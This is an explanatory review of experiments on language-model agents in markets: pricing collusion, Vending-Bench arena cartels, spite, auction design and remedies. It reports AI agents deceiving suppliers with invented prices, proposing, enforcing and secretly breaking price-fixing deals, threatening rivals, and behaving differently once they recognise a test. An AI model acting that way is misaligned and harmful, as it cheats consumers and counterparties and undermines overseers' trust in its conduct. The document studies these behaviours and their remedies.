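| Both short-sighted | 1.47 | 0% |
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| Both patient, one cannot see its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Both patient, one a smaller model | 1.78 | 21% |
| Patient model and a Q-learner that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% |
| Patient model and a Q-learner that is still learning | 1.58 | 8% |

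Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences between sellers make collusion fragile, but their results for patience and data don't quite establish this. The mixed-patience price is about midway between the prices of the two matched pairs, which could mean only that one of the two sellers was short-sighted. They also didn't test a pair in which both sellers lacked data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of unequal information from the effect of less information.

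Their theory doesn't fully explain the effect of data either. In their model, a seller cheats by dropping to the competitive price, and collusion ends for good once its rival notices. By their formula, collusion at the monopoly price in this market lasts only if each seller values a euro earned next round at 0.21 euros or more today when its rival notices every cut, and at 0.35 or more when the rival notices half of them. Sellers who value it at 0.95 should keep colluding even if the rival notices only one cut in twenty, and a seller can see its own sales fall when its rival cuts its price. In the run that the paper describes, the seller without data simply stayed at 1.60 and never tried a higher price, and the other settled just below it at 1.55.

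The Q-learners had trained against other Q-learners before they played against the language model. Keppo and colleagues suggest that they couldn't interpret its attempts to cooperate. Unfamiliarity alone might explain the result, though, since Calvano's trained Q-learners also lost most of their extra profit when they were paired with a new Q-learner.

Models of different sizes took 458 rounds to reach agreement, compared with 195 for models of the same size, but their prices were barely lower. The larger model held its price steady early on, and the smaller one gradually followed.

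Adding sellers made collusion harder, but by less than the published figures suggest. Keppo and colleagues compare every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Adding sellers lowers the competitive price and raises the monopoly price, so the next table shows both prices recalculated from the market's demand formula.

| Patient sellers | Average price | Published rise above 1.47 | Competitive price for this number | Monopoly price for this number | Share of the way to monopoly |
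|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 1.93 | 73% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 2.00 | 100% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 2.05 | 42% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 2.10 | 26% |

Five sellers charged about 15% more than five competing sellers should, although the 3% figure makes them look almost competitive. The 15% is a low estimate because these runs never settled and the published figure is the lowest of the five prices in the final round.

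### What the agent sees

The same model can also price high or low depending on how a firm connects it to the market. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using Gemini 3 Flash in a harsher market, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. One agent, like those of Fish and colleagues, set a price each round using a full record that included its rival's prices. The other acted only once every 25 rounds. It saw a summary of its own results but not its rival's prices, and gave a probability for each of 21 possible prices. A program then used those probabilities to draw prices.

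Two Fish-type agents kept prices so high that customers received 15% of the total gain from trade. When both sellers used the summary-based agent, customers received 95%.

To find the cause of the high prices, Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in the original two-seller market. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's prices roughly halved the gap between actual and competitive prices, as did replacing the full record with a summary. With a similar combination of changes and one decision every 50 rounds, prices were only 13% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

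Hiding prices doesn't always restore competition. When a summary-based agent that acted every round competed with a Fish-type agent, its own sales showed that high prices were still profitable. It followed its rival's price increases and earned 71% of the combined profit in the last 100 rounds.

When both agents could see each other's prices, the Fish-type agent charged the maximum in each of the last 100 rounds. Its rival matched that price in about two thirds of those rounds and undercut it by one step in the rest, taking every customer when it did. The Fish-type agent never responded. This is a single run, but it shows that a price can stay high even when no agent retaliates against undercutting.

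The agent that acted every 25 rounds earned 71% to 72% of the combined profit against older learning algorithms, mostly by undercutting them while they were still learning. A firm might therefore adopt a language model because it competes well, and prices might rise only once its rivals adopt one too.

### Dividing the market

Firms can also avoid competing by selling different products. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a model choose how much of two products to make over 50 rounds. In the main version, each firm could make one product for 40 and the other for 50, and the product that was cheaper to make was different for each firm. The price of each product was 100 minus half its total quantity.

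If both firms compete in both products, the price is about 63 and each firm earns about 1,444 per round. If each makes only the product it can produce more cheaply, the price rises to 70 and each earns 1,800. Either firm could then earn an extra 200 in a round by making 20 units of the other product, which would reduce its rival's profit by 600.

Many of the six models divided the market to some extent. In a run with GPT-4.1 that Lin and colleagues describe in detail, each product ended up with a single seller, and consumers' gains fell to 73% of the competitive level. GPT-4.1 also split the market when the costs were 49 and 50, so the firms didn't need a large cost advantage to specialise.

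Lin and colleagues take the firms' failure to re-enter each other's markets as a sign that the firms expected retaliation. But the instructions had suggested leaving. According to them, producing little or none of a product might be justified, "especially when marginal costs are high", and each firm had one product with high marginal costs. One Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent also wrote in its notes about going back into a market it had left.

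### When the prompt recommends cooperation

In some experiments, the prompt also explains how to cooperate. In the bidding game from *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, players share a prize in proportion to their bids. One prompt stated that everyone gains if all bids fall together, and told the agent to signal with a low bid, match a rival that bid low, and punish one that took advantage. With two players and a prize of 2, each bids 0.5 in equilibrium and earns 0.5. Agents given this prompt moved towards much lower bids. If both bid 0.1, for example, each would earn 0.9.

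This shows that Gemini can carry out a collusive plan, but not that it would think of one on its own. In its reasoning, one agent attributed its higher profit to the prompt's "Key Insight". When the instructions only asked the agents to maximize total profit over several rounds, they changed their actions slowly, and the outcome depended on their random opening moves.

The same paper includes a Cournot game whose printed instructions contain no such advice. Two agents started at the equilibrium output of 5 each and within five rounds cut it to 3.75, the level that maximises their joint profit. The researchers then forced one firm to produce 5.625. The second firm raised its output to 5, slightly above its most profitable response of about 4.7, and returned to 3.75 once the first firm had cut its output. In the final round, the second firm maximised its own profit. This looks more like spontaneous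 collusion, but the researchers also write that cooperation depends on telling agents that the game isn't zero-sum, so the published run may have included that hint.

A firm could also end up with a collusive prompt by trial and error. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that ordinary agents colluded on average across runs, but not steadily. After an automated process improved their prompts, the agents kept prices high and stable, including in markets with different demand. A firm that keeps whichever prompt earns the most might get the same result without intending to.

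### Strategy, caution or poor optimisation

A seller might keep its price high because its rival would punish a cut, because it wrongly predicts punishment, or because it hasn't learned that a lower price would earn more. Prices alone can't distinguish these explanations. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) shows this with a small model trained in two ways. Some copies learned to price against a rival that always matched their last price, and others against a rival that kept undercutting them. When two copies with the same training were paired, they charged 2.00 and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, whichever training they had. The researchers then forced one seller in each pair to cut its price by 10%. Sellers trained against the price-matching rival didn't respond, so the cut was profitable. Sellers trained against the undercutting rival matched the cut, which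 made it unprofitable in four of nine training runs.

Poor optimisation clearly accounts for some high prices. Keppo and colleagues repeated their tests with GPT-5-mini, and two patient sellers settled at 2.31, far above the monopoly price. Each earned about 0.24 per potential customer according to the demand formula, hardly more than the 0.22 they would have earned at the competitive price. Either could have made 0.51 for a round by dropping its price to about 1.76. Two short-sighted sellers settled at 1.05, almost at cost, though either could have more than tripled its profit by charging about 1.33. GPT-5-mini seems to have treated being patient as an instruction to price high and being short-sighted as an instruction to price low.

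Another sign of poor optimisation is a price that depends on the currency unit. Multiplying all the money amounts by ten should not change where the price falls relative to the competitive and monopoly levels, but it did for six of the seven open-model agents that Tran and Yu tested with their own prompt. Qwen3-8B's price went from well above the monopoly level to just below it.

However, GPT-4 and DeepSeek both found the best price when they had no competitor. DeepSeek's patient pairs settled at exactly 1.80, which is also the best price for a lone seller of one product in this market. This may be a coincidence, but the agents could have been pricing partly as though they had no rival.

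Caution is the best-supported explanation for GPT-4's pricing, since planting a worry about price wars raised its prices. The evidence that it punished rivals is weak. Fish and colleagues found that when one seller cut its price by 10 cents, the other's next price was about 1 cent lower with the profit prompt and 0.2 cents lower with the undercutting prompt. They read this as consistent with reward and punishment. But Tran and Yu calculated that a seller that cares only about the current round should respond to a 10-cent cut by lowering its own price 3 to 4 cents. When they told an open model to ignore the future, its price also tended to follow its rival's, and the link was twice as strong as GPT-4's.

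*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) proposes a stricter standard for collusion: a price cut should raise the seller's profit in the short run, other sellers should respond in a way that hurts that seller, and the high prices should disappear when the agents are short-sighted. DeepSeek meets the third condition. It also meets the first, since undercutting a price of 1.80 would have raised its profit by about 11% for one round. The second is untested because nobody forced a price cut to see how the rival would respond.

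Tran and Yu ran that test on several other models. They copied a market partway through a run, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price by 10%, and compared what the rival seller did in the two versions. Of nine untrained pricing agents, only GPT-5.2 punished the cut. It matched the full cut, whereas a seller maximising its current profit would have matched about 37% of it.

Even so, GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Its average price was above the monopoly level, but its profit was only 27% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. It seems able to punish a rival, but it also seems to misjudge the market. Each session lasted only 100 rounds, and prices were still falling at the end of two sessions.

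Forcing one seller to cut its price is also an imperfect test of whether sellers punish price cuts. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) cites work on Q-learners in which a rival responded to the forced cut by lowering its own price, prices then recovered, and the original cut was unprofitable, even though the sellers' strategies were not a true system of punishment. Ruling out such a false positive would mean testing every possible deviation, which is impractical with more than a few prices.

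What the models write does not reliably show how they will behave. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and the open models did so in up to 16%, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 through ChatGPT whether its pricing help would lead them to collude, it said no.

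## What happens when market agents can talk, bargain and trade?

When language models can message one another, they often propose fixing prices, even if their instructions never mention cooperation. But these agreements aren't binding, and some models break them within a day.

### Six traders and a message channel

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* tested 13 models in a market with three buyers and three sellers. Each game lasted eight rounds. In every round, buyers submitted bids and sellers submitted asks, the lowest prices they would take, and each matched pair traded at the midpoint between their bid and ask. Agents could see past trades but not one another's current offers. Their only goal was to "maximize cumulative profit across the whole trading session".

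They could also send messages to any buyer or seller through a channel described in the prompt as similar to WhatsApp. The prompt included instructions for sending a message and for staying silent, but no suggestions about what to discuss.

The midpoint rule gives sellers a reason to ask for more than they need. Suppose a buyer bids $93 and a seller's cost is $50. Raising the ask from $55 to $85 raises the price from $74 to $89, so the seller earns $15 more unless another seller asks for less and wins the buyer. Sellers can remove that risk if they all agree to ask for more. In one game, Grok 4 proposed a minimum price and told each seller what to ask. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that the sellers had pushed the price from 66 to 83.

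OpenAI's o3 then read the logs and rated each model's conduct out of 10 for illegality. The table shows how often each model scored 7 or more. Qwen-3 235B, which can work with or without lengthy reasoning, did so in 57% of games.

| Models that reason at length | Games scored 7 or more | Models that answer directly | Games scored 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 75% | Mistral Medium 3 | 47% |
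| DeepSeek R1 | 71% | Claude Opus 4 | 36% |
| o4-mini | 62% | Claude Sonnet 4 | 32% |
| o3 | 51% | DeepSeek V3 | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | GPT-4o | 23% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 30% | Grok 3 Beta | 19% |

The reasoning models average 55% and the others 31%. The comparison between the two DeepSeek models is the most informative, because R1 is a version of V3 trained to reason.

The ranking depends on the judgement of a single model, o3, which was also one of the contestants. Its standard for illegal conduct is a bigger problem. o3 gave Grok 3 Beta a 9 for repeatedly agreeing with one buyer that both would name the same price. Exchanges often ban such prearranged trades, but a buyer and a seller who agree on a price are not a cartel.

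The researchers also ran games in which sellers could not message each other, and neither could buyers. In one of these, DeepSeek R1, acting as a seller, told a buyer to bid 50 while it asked 14, so that they would trade at 32 and undercut everyone else. The judge gave this 10 out of 10 and called it textbook collusion, although R1 was competing with the other sellers by offering a lower price.

Different models also played in the same games, so a model's score depends partly on which other models it played with. In one game, o3 identified both Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as starting the sellers' price scheme. The scores rate the agents' conduct rather than its effect on prices, so they don't measure how much buyers lost.

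Even so, the messages clearly show that models from several developers proposed fixing prices without being asked. The prompt may have made this easier, because it described the agent as "solely" an execution algorithm and left risk checks to another system. A model could therefore have treated compliance with the law as outside its role.

### Competing vending machines

In a longer experiment called *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. The model finds suppliers online, orders by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee of $2. According to the prompt, the model will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year.

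In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but Andon Labs scores each model separately. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that customers almost always pick the cheapest option, so small price differences matter a great deal.

| Arena test in 2026 | Models | Price agreements |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 against three others, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro | Opus 4.6 recruited all three rivals |
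| May | Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 joined cartels, less often than earlier Claude models |
| June | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 proposed them, Opus 4.8 accepted some, GPT-5.5 accepted none |
| July | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | All three made agreements and broke them |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | None |

In February, the models were told to do "whatever it takes" to maximise their bank balance, BusinessDay reports. Playing alone, Claude Opus 4.6 ended with an average of $8,017, compared with $5,478 for Gemini 3 Pro and $3,591 for GPT-5.2. In the arena, it organised all four sellers into a cartel, according to Claude World. Futurism adds that the price of water rose to $3, and that Opus 4.6 sent rivals to expensive suppliers and sold stock at a markup to those running out. Inc. quotes Andon Labs as calling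 the model "highly motivated to win".

Claude Opus 4.8 colluded less but enforced its agreements with threats. In one run it accepted a rival's proposal and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. When another seller undercut the agreed price, Opus 4.8 warned that the seller "would bleed out first" in a price war. This is collusion even under Ivaldi and colleagues' strict definition, which most of the silent pricing agents didn't meet.

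Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports five arena games in which Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices. In one run it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent other agents about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8 did, and a larger share of its emails were about coordinating.

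Fable 5 started cartels but still finished last, behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. If two of three sellers hold their price at $2.15 and customers buy the cheapest bottle, the third can win every sale by charging $2.14. GPT-5.5 may have profited by undercutting the agreements it refused to join. But Fable 5 also did worse than Opus 4.7 when each ran a machine alone, so it may have been a weaker manager.

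### The $2.15 agreement

*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) draws on a TechCrunch article to describe the July test. Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, sold drinks on a busy tourist street in San Francisco. They emailed one another under human names and knew the others were language models, but not which was which. They could also report problems to "management", which always replied that it might or might not act, and never did.

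All three were paying $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. It promised that everyone would sell out at a profit within a couple of days (TechCrunch, quoted in Reece, 2026). When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus accused Sol of manipulation but said it would not report Sol's price cut, which it considered competitive rather than fraudulent. When Opus matched Sol's price of $2.14, Sol complained to management and asked for Opus to be fined or disqualified.

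Opus then suggested that each seller stock different products. Sol wanted minimum prices instead, and Opus refused because it recognised that agreeing on them would break the Sherman Act, the main American law against price-fixing. Dividing up the products would break it too. Later Opus wrote to Sol under the subject line "Stop the penny war" and offered to fix prices after all. Its private reasoning shows that it planned to keep undercutting Sol on the most profitable products. Sol turned the offer down and reported it.

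Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi one, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). These counts don't show which model was least reliable, since an agent that makes more agreements has more to break. In one case, Opus and Kimi had agreed on prices without Sol, and Sol undercut them both. Opus lowered its prices immediately but waited a week to tell Kimi.

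Vending Times also gives $11,182 as Opus 5's average balance in this contest. Andon Labs' leaderboard lists that figure as Opus 5's average when it ran a machine alone, so it isn't evidence that breaking agreements earned it more money.

### A round without cartels

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no collusion in four arena games from the September round. Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games, but Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and rejected it every time. The rivals had also changed, but those refusals suggest that much of the difference came from the model.

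GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games. The table compares each model's average balance in the arena with its average over six solo runs.

| Model | Balance alone | Balance in the arena | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

All three earned less with rivals next door, as expected of competing sellers. The location may also have affected sales, so the differences only roughly measure how much competition reduced their earnings.

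### Bargaining with suppliers

The models that refused to collude still lied when they bought stock. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows it made the number up.

In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying a supplier $1.35 for a soda. It asked for a price of $1.00 and didn't get it, then told a second supplier that it was already paying $1.00. The second supplier matched the invented price. For a machine that sells soda at $2.15, the lower price raises the margin from 80 cents to $1.15, the same gain as raising the retail price to $2.50 without losing any customers.

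On another occasion, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a former distributor's price list. Grok 4.7 asked a wholesaler to match a price of $2.45, then told another supplier that the wholesaler was already charging $2.45, when it was actually charging $2.55. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. GPT-6 Astra never lied and had the highest balance of any model playing alone, $15,515, so lying isn't necessary for success.

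Other models were easy to cheat. After negotiating, Opus 4.8 paid about twice what Opus 4.7 did, and it sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers. In one run it lost more than $9,000 to a "membership" offer.

### Was any of this spite?

A seller that cared only about its own profit might make Sol's one-cent cut, even though the cut looks hostile. Suppose every customer buys one bottle from the cheapest machine, and sellers with equal prices split the customers evenly. At $2.15, each of the three sellers earns about 22 cents per customer. If Sol cuts its price to $2.14 while the others stay at $2.15, it earns 64 cents per customer and they earn nothing.

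The cut also carried little risk if rivals only matched it. With all three sellers at $2.14, each would have earned a third of a cent less per customer than under the agreement. A price war would have cost more. At $1.60, each seller would have earned about 3 cents per customer, and a little over two days at that price would have cancelled the gain from one day of undercutting.

Selling below cost would be better evidence of spite. At $1.40, Sol would lose 10 cents on every bottle while keeping customers from its rivals. But Sol could also be doing this to profit later, because a seller that fails to pay its daily fee for more than ten days in a row drops out and leaves its customers to the others.

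Making a rival dependent can be profitable too. Fable 5 planned to become a competitor's wholesaler, which it described as both an opportunity to profit and a way of "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". Opus 5 offered rivals large wholesale discounts if they followed its demands on retail prices. A discount of 10 cents a bottle costs little if it stops a rival from taking sales that earn 64 cents each.

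Spite is hard to distinguish from profit-seeking in the arena because the machines share customers, so almost anything that hurts a rival also helps the agent. Sending a competitor to an expensive supplier takes one email and makes it harder for that competitor to undercut the agent's prices. Sol's request to disqualify Opus took as little effort and would have removed a competitor if management had acted on it.

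The cartels are evidence against spite, because an agent that cared only about relative profit would gain nothing from an agreement that everyone keeps. Such an agent might still join one seller against another, or propose an agreement intending to break it, as Sol may have done. But Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 acted as sellers would if they wanted an agreement to last. Opus 4.6 recruited all its rivals, and Opus 4.8 kept its prices up and pressed the others to do the same.

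A model might also have played to outrank the others. The published prompt mentions only the agent's own balance, but Сизов describes the mission as making more money than the other models. A model that recognised the game as a benchmark could also infer that rank mattered. Similarly, some models gave up points to gain a lead when Ramamoorthy and colleagues described their game as an evaluation.

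The last day of the simulated year would allow a better test. Earlier in the year, an agent can recover its losses from a price war if the war pushes a rival to raise its price again. On the last day there is no time for that, so an agent that gave up its own sales revenue to punish a rival would probably be acting out of spite or a wish to finish ahead. Giving the agents separate groups of customers would also help, because hurting a rival would then bring no extra sales.

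### Playing to the test

The models often identified their setting as a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real. Opus 4.8 sometimes refused to collude, reasoning that the simulation might penalize collusion, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused on ethical grounds.

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, accepts that this awareness may have affected the July results but doesn't think it excuses them. He argues that people who commit crimes in video games don't worry us because we trust them to know what is real, and that it is less clear that AI models can tell.

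Recognising a test can also make a model worse at business. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the single-player version and recalled details of the paper describing it, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were test questions. Its orders were too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and it finished twelfth. A model's conduct in the arena may therefore reflect what it expects from a test as much as how it would run a real business.

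### Do language models inflate bubbles?

In an asset market, a trader can resell what it buys, so paying more than an asset is worth isn't always a mistake. Economists study this with assets whose value anyone can calculate. Suppose an asset pays an average dividend of $0.70 per round, cash earns 5% interest per round, and the experimenter buys the asset back for $14 at the end. The asset is worth $14 throughout to a risk-neutral trader, because $14 in cash also earns $0.70 a round. Economists call this $14 the asset's fundamental value.

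People in such markets often push the price well above the fundamental value, and the price then crashes as the market nears its end. A trader who buys at $20 can still make money by selling at $25, but whoever holds the asset last loses money.

Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*, put language models into a market of this type. In some sessions all the traders were copies of one model, and in others they were a mix of different models. Prices generally stayed near the fundamental value, with only a weak tendency towards bubbles. The models' strategies also varied less than people's.

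The models did not overbid as people do. One likely reason is that the instructions gave traders enough information to work out the fundamental value, and older models made larger errors in auctions where the value was uncertain. Real assets rarely have a known value, so the result may not carry over to them.

### Agents that shop for people

In other markets, language models trade on behalf of users. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft, called *Magentic Marketplace*, where some agents shopped for customers and others sold for businesses. The agents searched for one another, exchanged messages and agreed on purchases.

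With ideal search results, the best models came close to the best possible outcome for customers, but they did much worse as the market grew. All of them strongly favoured the first offer they received, and replying quickly gave a seller an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality did.

A buyer's agent that tends to accept the first offer can overpay even if its goal isn't to win or to hurt a rival. If one seller quickly offers a meal for $12 and another later offers it for $9, the agent may already have accepted the first offer. The second seller then has little reason to charge less, so prices can stay high even if the sellers never collude.

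## Which rules reduce overbidding and collusion?

In Israel's 2020 auction of 5G spectrum, the telecoms group Cellcom paid 30% more than its rival Pelephone for a worse set of frequencies. Cellcom's chief executive said the other bidders "chose to hurt us". The company challenged the auction's design in court and lost. Aradhye, Lagziel and Solan (2025), in *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents*, start from this case and work out in which auctions no bidder can hurt another without also hurting itself.

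### Auctions that leave no room for spite

The bidders in Aradhye and colleagues' model are only mildly spiteful. Each puts its own profit first and harms a rival only if doing so doesn't reduce that profit. Aradhye and colleagues argue that this is realistic because shareholders rarely accept a loss just to inflict a larger one on a competitor.

A set of bids is a spite-free equilibrium if no bidder can raise its profit by changing only its own bid, and no bidder can make a rival worse off that way without lowering its own profit or making another rival better off. The goal is for truthful bids to pass this test whatever the bidders' values are, so that no bidder would want to change its bid even after learning everyone else's value.

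The second-price auction fails because a losing bidder can reduce its rival's surplus without reducing its own. Suppose a bidder values the item at 0.4 and its rival values it at 0.9. If both bid their values, the rival pays 0.4 and earns 0.5. If the bidder bids 0.8 instead, it still loses and earns nothing, but the rival's surplus drops to 0.1. In the usual first-price equilibrium, the problem is that the loser can regret its bid. A rival with a value of 0.7 wins by bidding 0.35, when the bidder could have won with 0.36 and earned 0.04.

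Aradhye and colleagues propose a threshold mechanism. The seller puts the bidders in a fixed order, sets a price for each in advance, and offers the item to each in turn at that bidder's price until one accepts. A losing bidder cannot change what the winner pays. They prove that only auctions of this kind are both spite-free and guaranteed never to make truthful bidders lose money.

For two bidders with values between 0 and 1, the paper's formula gives prices of 0.625 for the first in line and 0.5 for the second. The table compares this with the second-price auction.

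| Auction with two bidders | Seller's average revenue | Bidders' combined average profit | Item unsold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price, no spite | 0.333 | 0.333 | Never |
| Second-price, α = 1 | 0.556 | 0.111 | Never |
| Fixed prices in order, mild spite | 0.391 | 0.148 | 31% of the time |

The remedy leaves the bidders almost as badly off as the spite did. The bidder in our example, who values the item at 0.4, can never buy it, and about 8% of the time the item goes to whichever bidder values it less. Better prices wouldn't solve this, because a spite-free auction that treated all bidders alike, or that never sold to a lower bidder over a higher one, could never sell the item at all. The waste becomes negligible when there are very many bidders.

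The design also fails against stronger spite. Suppose the first bidder in line has a value of 0.55 and α = 1, which means it is rewarded for the gap between its profit and its rival's. Buying at 0.625 loses it 0.075, but declining gives the rival an average surplus of 0.125, so it still overpays.

### Making money from spite

A seller might prefer to exploit spite, since spiteful bidders pay more. Tang and Sandholm extended a 1981 result by the economist Roger Myerson to derive the auction that earns the most from such bidders. In Myerson's auction, the seller converts each bidder's value into a "virtual value" by subtracting an allowance for the profit it has to leave the bidder. The seller picks the bidder with the highest virtual value but keeps the item if none is positive. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a value v has a virtual value of 2v − 1, so the seller keeps the item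 when every value is 0.5 or less.

Tang and Sandholm adjust the virtual values for spite. In their auction, bidders pay even when the seller keeps the item, and the seller sometimes pays the losers when another bidder wins.

A spiteful bidder benefits when an item goes unsold, because its rival doesn't get it. If the rival is about to earn 0.2, a bidder with α = 0.5 would pay up to 0.1 to stop the sale. A payment to a losing bidder compensates it for the rival's success. This presumably makes the auction more attractive to that bidder, so the seller can charge it more in other outcomes.

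To set such payments, a seller needs a good idea of how spiteful its bidders are. It could ask them, but *Approaching Utopia* (2012) questions whether an auction should treat spite as one more preference to satisfy. Chen and Micali's *Auction Revenue in the General Spiteful-Utility Model* considers bidders who may also care about what their competitors pay and who wins, so the seller would need to learn even more about them.

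### When one remedy undermines another

Second-price auctions look like a good answer to the low bids that Q-learners drifted into in first-price auctions. But they also make spite cheap.

Suppose the same two bidders, with values of 0.4 and 0.9, know each other's values. In a second-price auction, our bidder can cost its rival 0.3 by raising its losing bid from 0.4 to 0.7. The only danger is that the rival unexpectedly bids less than 0.7. In a first-price auction where the rival bids 0.6, a losing bid has no effect on the rival. To deprive the rival of its 0.3 profit, our bidder would have to win at just over 0.6 and lose about 0.2 itself, which is worthwhile only if α is above two thirds.

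Deliberate agreements are also a problem. Suppose our bidder promises to bid zero. In a first-price auction, the rival profits by bidding low too, say 0.10, but our bidder could then break the promise, bid 0.11 and earn 0.29.

In a second-price auction, the rival can bid its full 0.9 and still pay nothing. Our bidder can't gain by breaking its promise, because winning would cost it 0.9.

| | First-price | Second-price |
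|---|---|---|
| Cost to our bidder of taking 0.3 from its rival | About 0.2 | Nothing |
| Gain to our bidder from breaking a promise not to compete | 0.29 | Nothing |

The second-price rule stops Q-learners from drifting into low bids, but it makes a negotiated agreement easier to keep, which matters for language models that can message each other. Spite would help the seller, since a spiteful partner could break the agreement by bidding 0.8 at no cost to itself.

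A minimum price is a reasonable compromise. If the seller refuses bids below 0.5, the colluding rival has to pay 0.5 instead of nothing, though a spiteful loser can still push the price higher. Telling losers the winning bid can make Q-learners compete in first-price auctions, and clock auctions help language models that misunderstand sealed bids. But neither measure stops a determined loser from raising the winner's price in a two-bidder clock auction.

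### Remedies tested on pricing agents

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tried three remedies in the two-seller market that Fish and colleagues had used. The sellers were copies of DeepSeek-V3.1, with either the profit prompt or the undercutting prompt. Each combination had seven runs of 300 rounds. The remedies were:

- a sentence in the prompt warning that a regulator monitors the market and may penalise sustained high prices
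- an automatic deduction from the profits of sellers that keep prices high
- a third seller that charges a random price between 1.43 and 1.52 each round

The table shows average prices over the last 50 rounds.

| Remedy | Profit prompt | Undercutting prompt | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.47 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.47 |
| Deduction | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| Third seller | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.39 |

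With the profit prompt, the warning cut the excess over the competitive price by a little over half, and the deduction cut it by about 86%. Agents with the undercutting prompt were already charging less than the competitive price. Their prices were slightly higher with the warning or the deduction, but with seven runs, that difference could easily be chance.

The deduction imitates damages in a cartel case. Each round, a program estimates the chance of detection from the average price over the last 25 rounds. It multiplies that chance by a running total of the seller's overcharges, which count for less as they get older. The agents didn't know about the formula and saw only a smaller profit.

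This worked surprisingly well. By Garra's formula, in a market of 100 potential customers, two sellers that both charged 1.65 would each keep about 26.9 per round after the deduction, compared with 22.3 at the competitive price. A successful cartel should therefore have lowered its price from 1.93 to about 1.65, not to 1.51. Perhaps the agents found it harder to settle on a high price because their profits shrank for no visible reason. The program also has to know the competitive price, which no regulator of a real market does.

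Adding a third seller had the largest effect, but some of that was ordinary competition, since an extra seller lowers the competitive price itself. Garra points out that this remedy also requires another seller to enter the market.

Penalties also worked in another kind of market. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (*Institutional AI*, 2026) used Lin and colleagues' market, in which two firms can divide two products between them. They paired GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash with copies of themselves and with each other, in 90 runs for each set of rules. Without rules, half the runs ended in severe market division. A written ban in the prompt made no reliable difference.

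Under the third set of rules, software checked for signs of market division and gave offenders a warning, then a fine, then a suspension. Offenders could regain good standing. Severe cases fell to 5.6%.

To deter collusion, the expected penalty has to be at least as large as the profit from colluding. In Lin and colleagues' example, dividing the market raises each firm's profit by about 356 per round. If the software catches half of all violations, the penalty has to be at least 712.

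Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured collusion only by how far each firm specialised and whether one firm dominated each product. Two firms that split both products equally and cut output of both would score zero for collusion, even though customers would pay more. The firms also received a notice every round listing what the software was monitoring, so some may have learned to avoid looking like a cartel without competing any harder.

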